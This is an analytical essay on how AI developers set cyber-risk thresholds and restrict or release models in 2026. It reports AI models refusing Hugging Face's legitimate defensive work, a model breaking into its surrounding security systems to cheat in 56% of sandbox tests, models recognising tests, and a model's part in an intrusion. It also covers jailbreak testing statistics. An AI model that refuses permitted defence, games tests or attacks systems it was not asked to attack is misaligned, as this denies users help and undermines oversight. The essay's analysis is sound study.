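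*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who put the release delay at "a certain number of weeks". Part of the delay came from the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and didn't restart its largest paused run until August 28. The delay therefore doesn't show how long the cyber results alone would have held up the release.

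OpenAI released a restricted version of the model to the public. Full access to its cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend advanced access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version, which refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

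OpenAI measured how often the model completed security work at two levels of access.

| Type of work | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits, used to confirm flaws | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, or simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Ordinary customers and vetted defenders therefore get almost opposite results from the same model. Even with Daybreak Blue, the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

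### What the refusal rate measures

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered the model without the filters that surround it in the released product. Other models had written the prompts to get past the defences of earlier GPT models, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI tried to limit a different bias by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training GPT-6 Astra.

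Forlini points out that the model still complied with 8.5% of the requests. The prompts were unusually hard to resist and the filters were missing, so this figure isn't the chance that an ordinary request for attack code will succeed. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps trying, so the true risk depends on the whole system.

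OpenAI's tests of the whole system were more reassuring. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Searches for new jailbreaks found some that got the system to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms, which could see how each layer of safeguards responded, found no jailbreaks that were serious by OpenAI's criteria. These results are good evidence about the attacks testers tried, but they can't rule out a better one, and OpenAI expects that some broadly effective jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind.

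Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also tested whether its models attack systems that nobody asked them to attack. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. OpenAI later cautioned that seeing no failures in tests doesn't show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere, partly because models can recognise tests.

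### Earlier decisions under uncertainty

Developers have often used the last-mile gap to justify a lower risk rating. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's cyber warning level but not its critical level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical.

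This kind of argument depends on tests that a model can fail. Once a model gets the maximum score, the test can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability. Developers have increasingly responded by applying stronger protections without waiting for proof that a model needs them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because of the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the protections before any model required them.

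In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and that month it deployed the first model it treated as High.

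Anthropic took a much bigger step in April, when it released Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing so that defenders could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Anthropic therefore restricted the model while that was still uncertain.

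OpenAI took a different approach to GPT-5.5 that spring. The model wasn't far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, yet OpenAI offered it publicly and relied on filters to stop misuse. The filters limited what most users could do, whereas Anthropic had mainly restricted who could use its model. Restricting access protects better against an undiscovered jailbreak, but it excludes defenders the developer hasn't chosen.

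Anthropic later extended its Glasswing programme to newer Mythos models and used its scanning tool to give open-source maintainers findings without unrestricted use of the model. But a head start protects the public only if someone fixes the flaws, and few of those in Anthropic's ledger were marked fixed by November.

### Google's and Anthropic's thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) described an emerging consensus among leading developers on cyber thresholds, but the developers' policies still differ in what they measure.

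Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets one critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google judges this using the kind of cost estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues made. An alert threshold is meant to prompt a closer assessment before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, it needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases it widely.

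Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. Anthropic says this framework sorts capabilities into tiers. Five days before it announced Mythos Preview, the company clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development even when the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require them.

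OpenAI's threshold describes abilities, which a laboratory can test directly. Google's describes expected harm, which also depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. It is closer to what the public cares about but harder to check, because two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about the expected harm.

Google also considers other companies' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. A model could therefore cross the critical threshold, which Google measures against a world without generative AI, and still qualify for release. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, but if every developer used it, the least cautious company could lower the standard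 for all of them.

Anthropic faces the same problem. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Models that anyone can download

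An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* lists several benefits. Users can keep their data private and rely on a version that the developer can't withdraw, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. But the developer can't monitor use, ban attackers or recall the model. Trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. A decision on whether to release an open model therefore has to rest mostly on what the model can do without safeguards.

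In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. The table gives results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model in June, and the US models were tested with their filters off.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
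|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws that led to code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was far behind at building exploits, but it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, much as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker who chooses weak targets may care more about that one completed attack than about the model's score of zero on code execution.

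Moonshot still released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it tried to reduce the danger by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

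The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. One likely reason is that skills learned from ordinary programming also help with attacks. The removal is still worthwhile for an open model, because users can't switch off a gap in its knowledge the way they can switch off a filter. But they can train the model further, so the gap may not last. Moonshot can't take back the weights, which became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

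The lag between open and closed models limits how long a restriction on a closed model can help. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a figure at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations used different methods, so the later estimate isn't evidence that the lag has grown.

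If a lag of six to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear in March or April 2027. This date is only an extrapolation, and progress is uneven. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the sudden jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Cost is unlikely to slow attackers down, since AISI put the cost of a full-length run on its ranges at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

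### The costs of the two errors

A developer can restrict a model that would have done little harm, or release one that turns out to be dangerous.

Unnecessary restrictions hurt defenders first. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack on its systems, but the models refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model instead. Large companies can apply for special access, but a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital may not know that it exists. The public is harmed too, because flaws stay unpatched for longer.

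A dangerous release hurts people who had no say in it, including those who have never used the model. Once the developer of a closed model notices the misuse, it can tighten its filters and ban accounts, but it can't return stolen data. The developer of an open model can't stop further misuse either.

A simple calculation shows how the balance of costs affects the decision. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the cost of restricting a harmless model, and D the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × D, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. Restriction is the better choice when:

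p > H/(H + D)

If a dangerous release would do 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. The 19 is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ratio. But this calculation shows why a developer might reasonably restrict a model because it can't rule out a dangerous capability. It also shows the value of good access programmes. If vetting defenders quickly halved the harm from an unnecessary restriction, restricting the model would be justified at any probability above about 2.6%.

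The formula leaves out time. If a comparable open model will arrive in six months, restricting a closed one prevents at most about six months of the additional harm. The delay can still be very valuable, but mostly if defenders use it to patch their systems.

### Exaggerated danger or late action

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger. Garrity bases this charge on how few of the flaws Anthropic found have been exploited by attackers. Fort's argument about small models, if right, would make restricting the largest ones less useful. Developers also have a commercial motive to exaggerate. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a crucial source of revenue, and a Critical rating suggests to buyers that the product is powerful.

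These are good reasons to discount a developer's own description of its model, but weaker reasons to reject the restrictions. The low number of attacks may partly reflect the caution that Garrity considers excessive, and Fort's argument is mainly about finding flaws, not exploiting them. The case that GPT-6 Astra is dangerous also no longer depends only on OpenAI, because Irregular and AISI both found large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol.

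Other critics worry that thresholds take effect too late. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this concern, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it while rated only High. OpenAI's definition of Critical focuses on hardened targets, but a model can do serious damage to less protected ones. OpenAI replies that its later tests indicate the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is a fair defence of the decision to release the model, but the intrusion happened during internal testing with reduced safeguards. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, although OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training and testing more broadly.

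Testers may also underestimate what others will get out of a model. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the framework's first version, Zvi argued that thresholds should allow for people going beyond what the developer can demonstrate. Google's alert thresholds are meant to provide such a margin, and Google can test more often if progress speeds up. But it can also move an alert threshold if it judges that a model that reached it is still far from the critical level. A margin also helps only if the developer tests a model whose capabilities fall within it. The jump on Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, released about two months apart, suggests that a new model could skip the margin.
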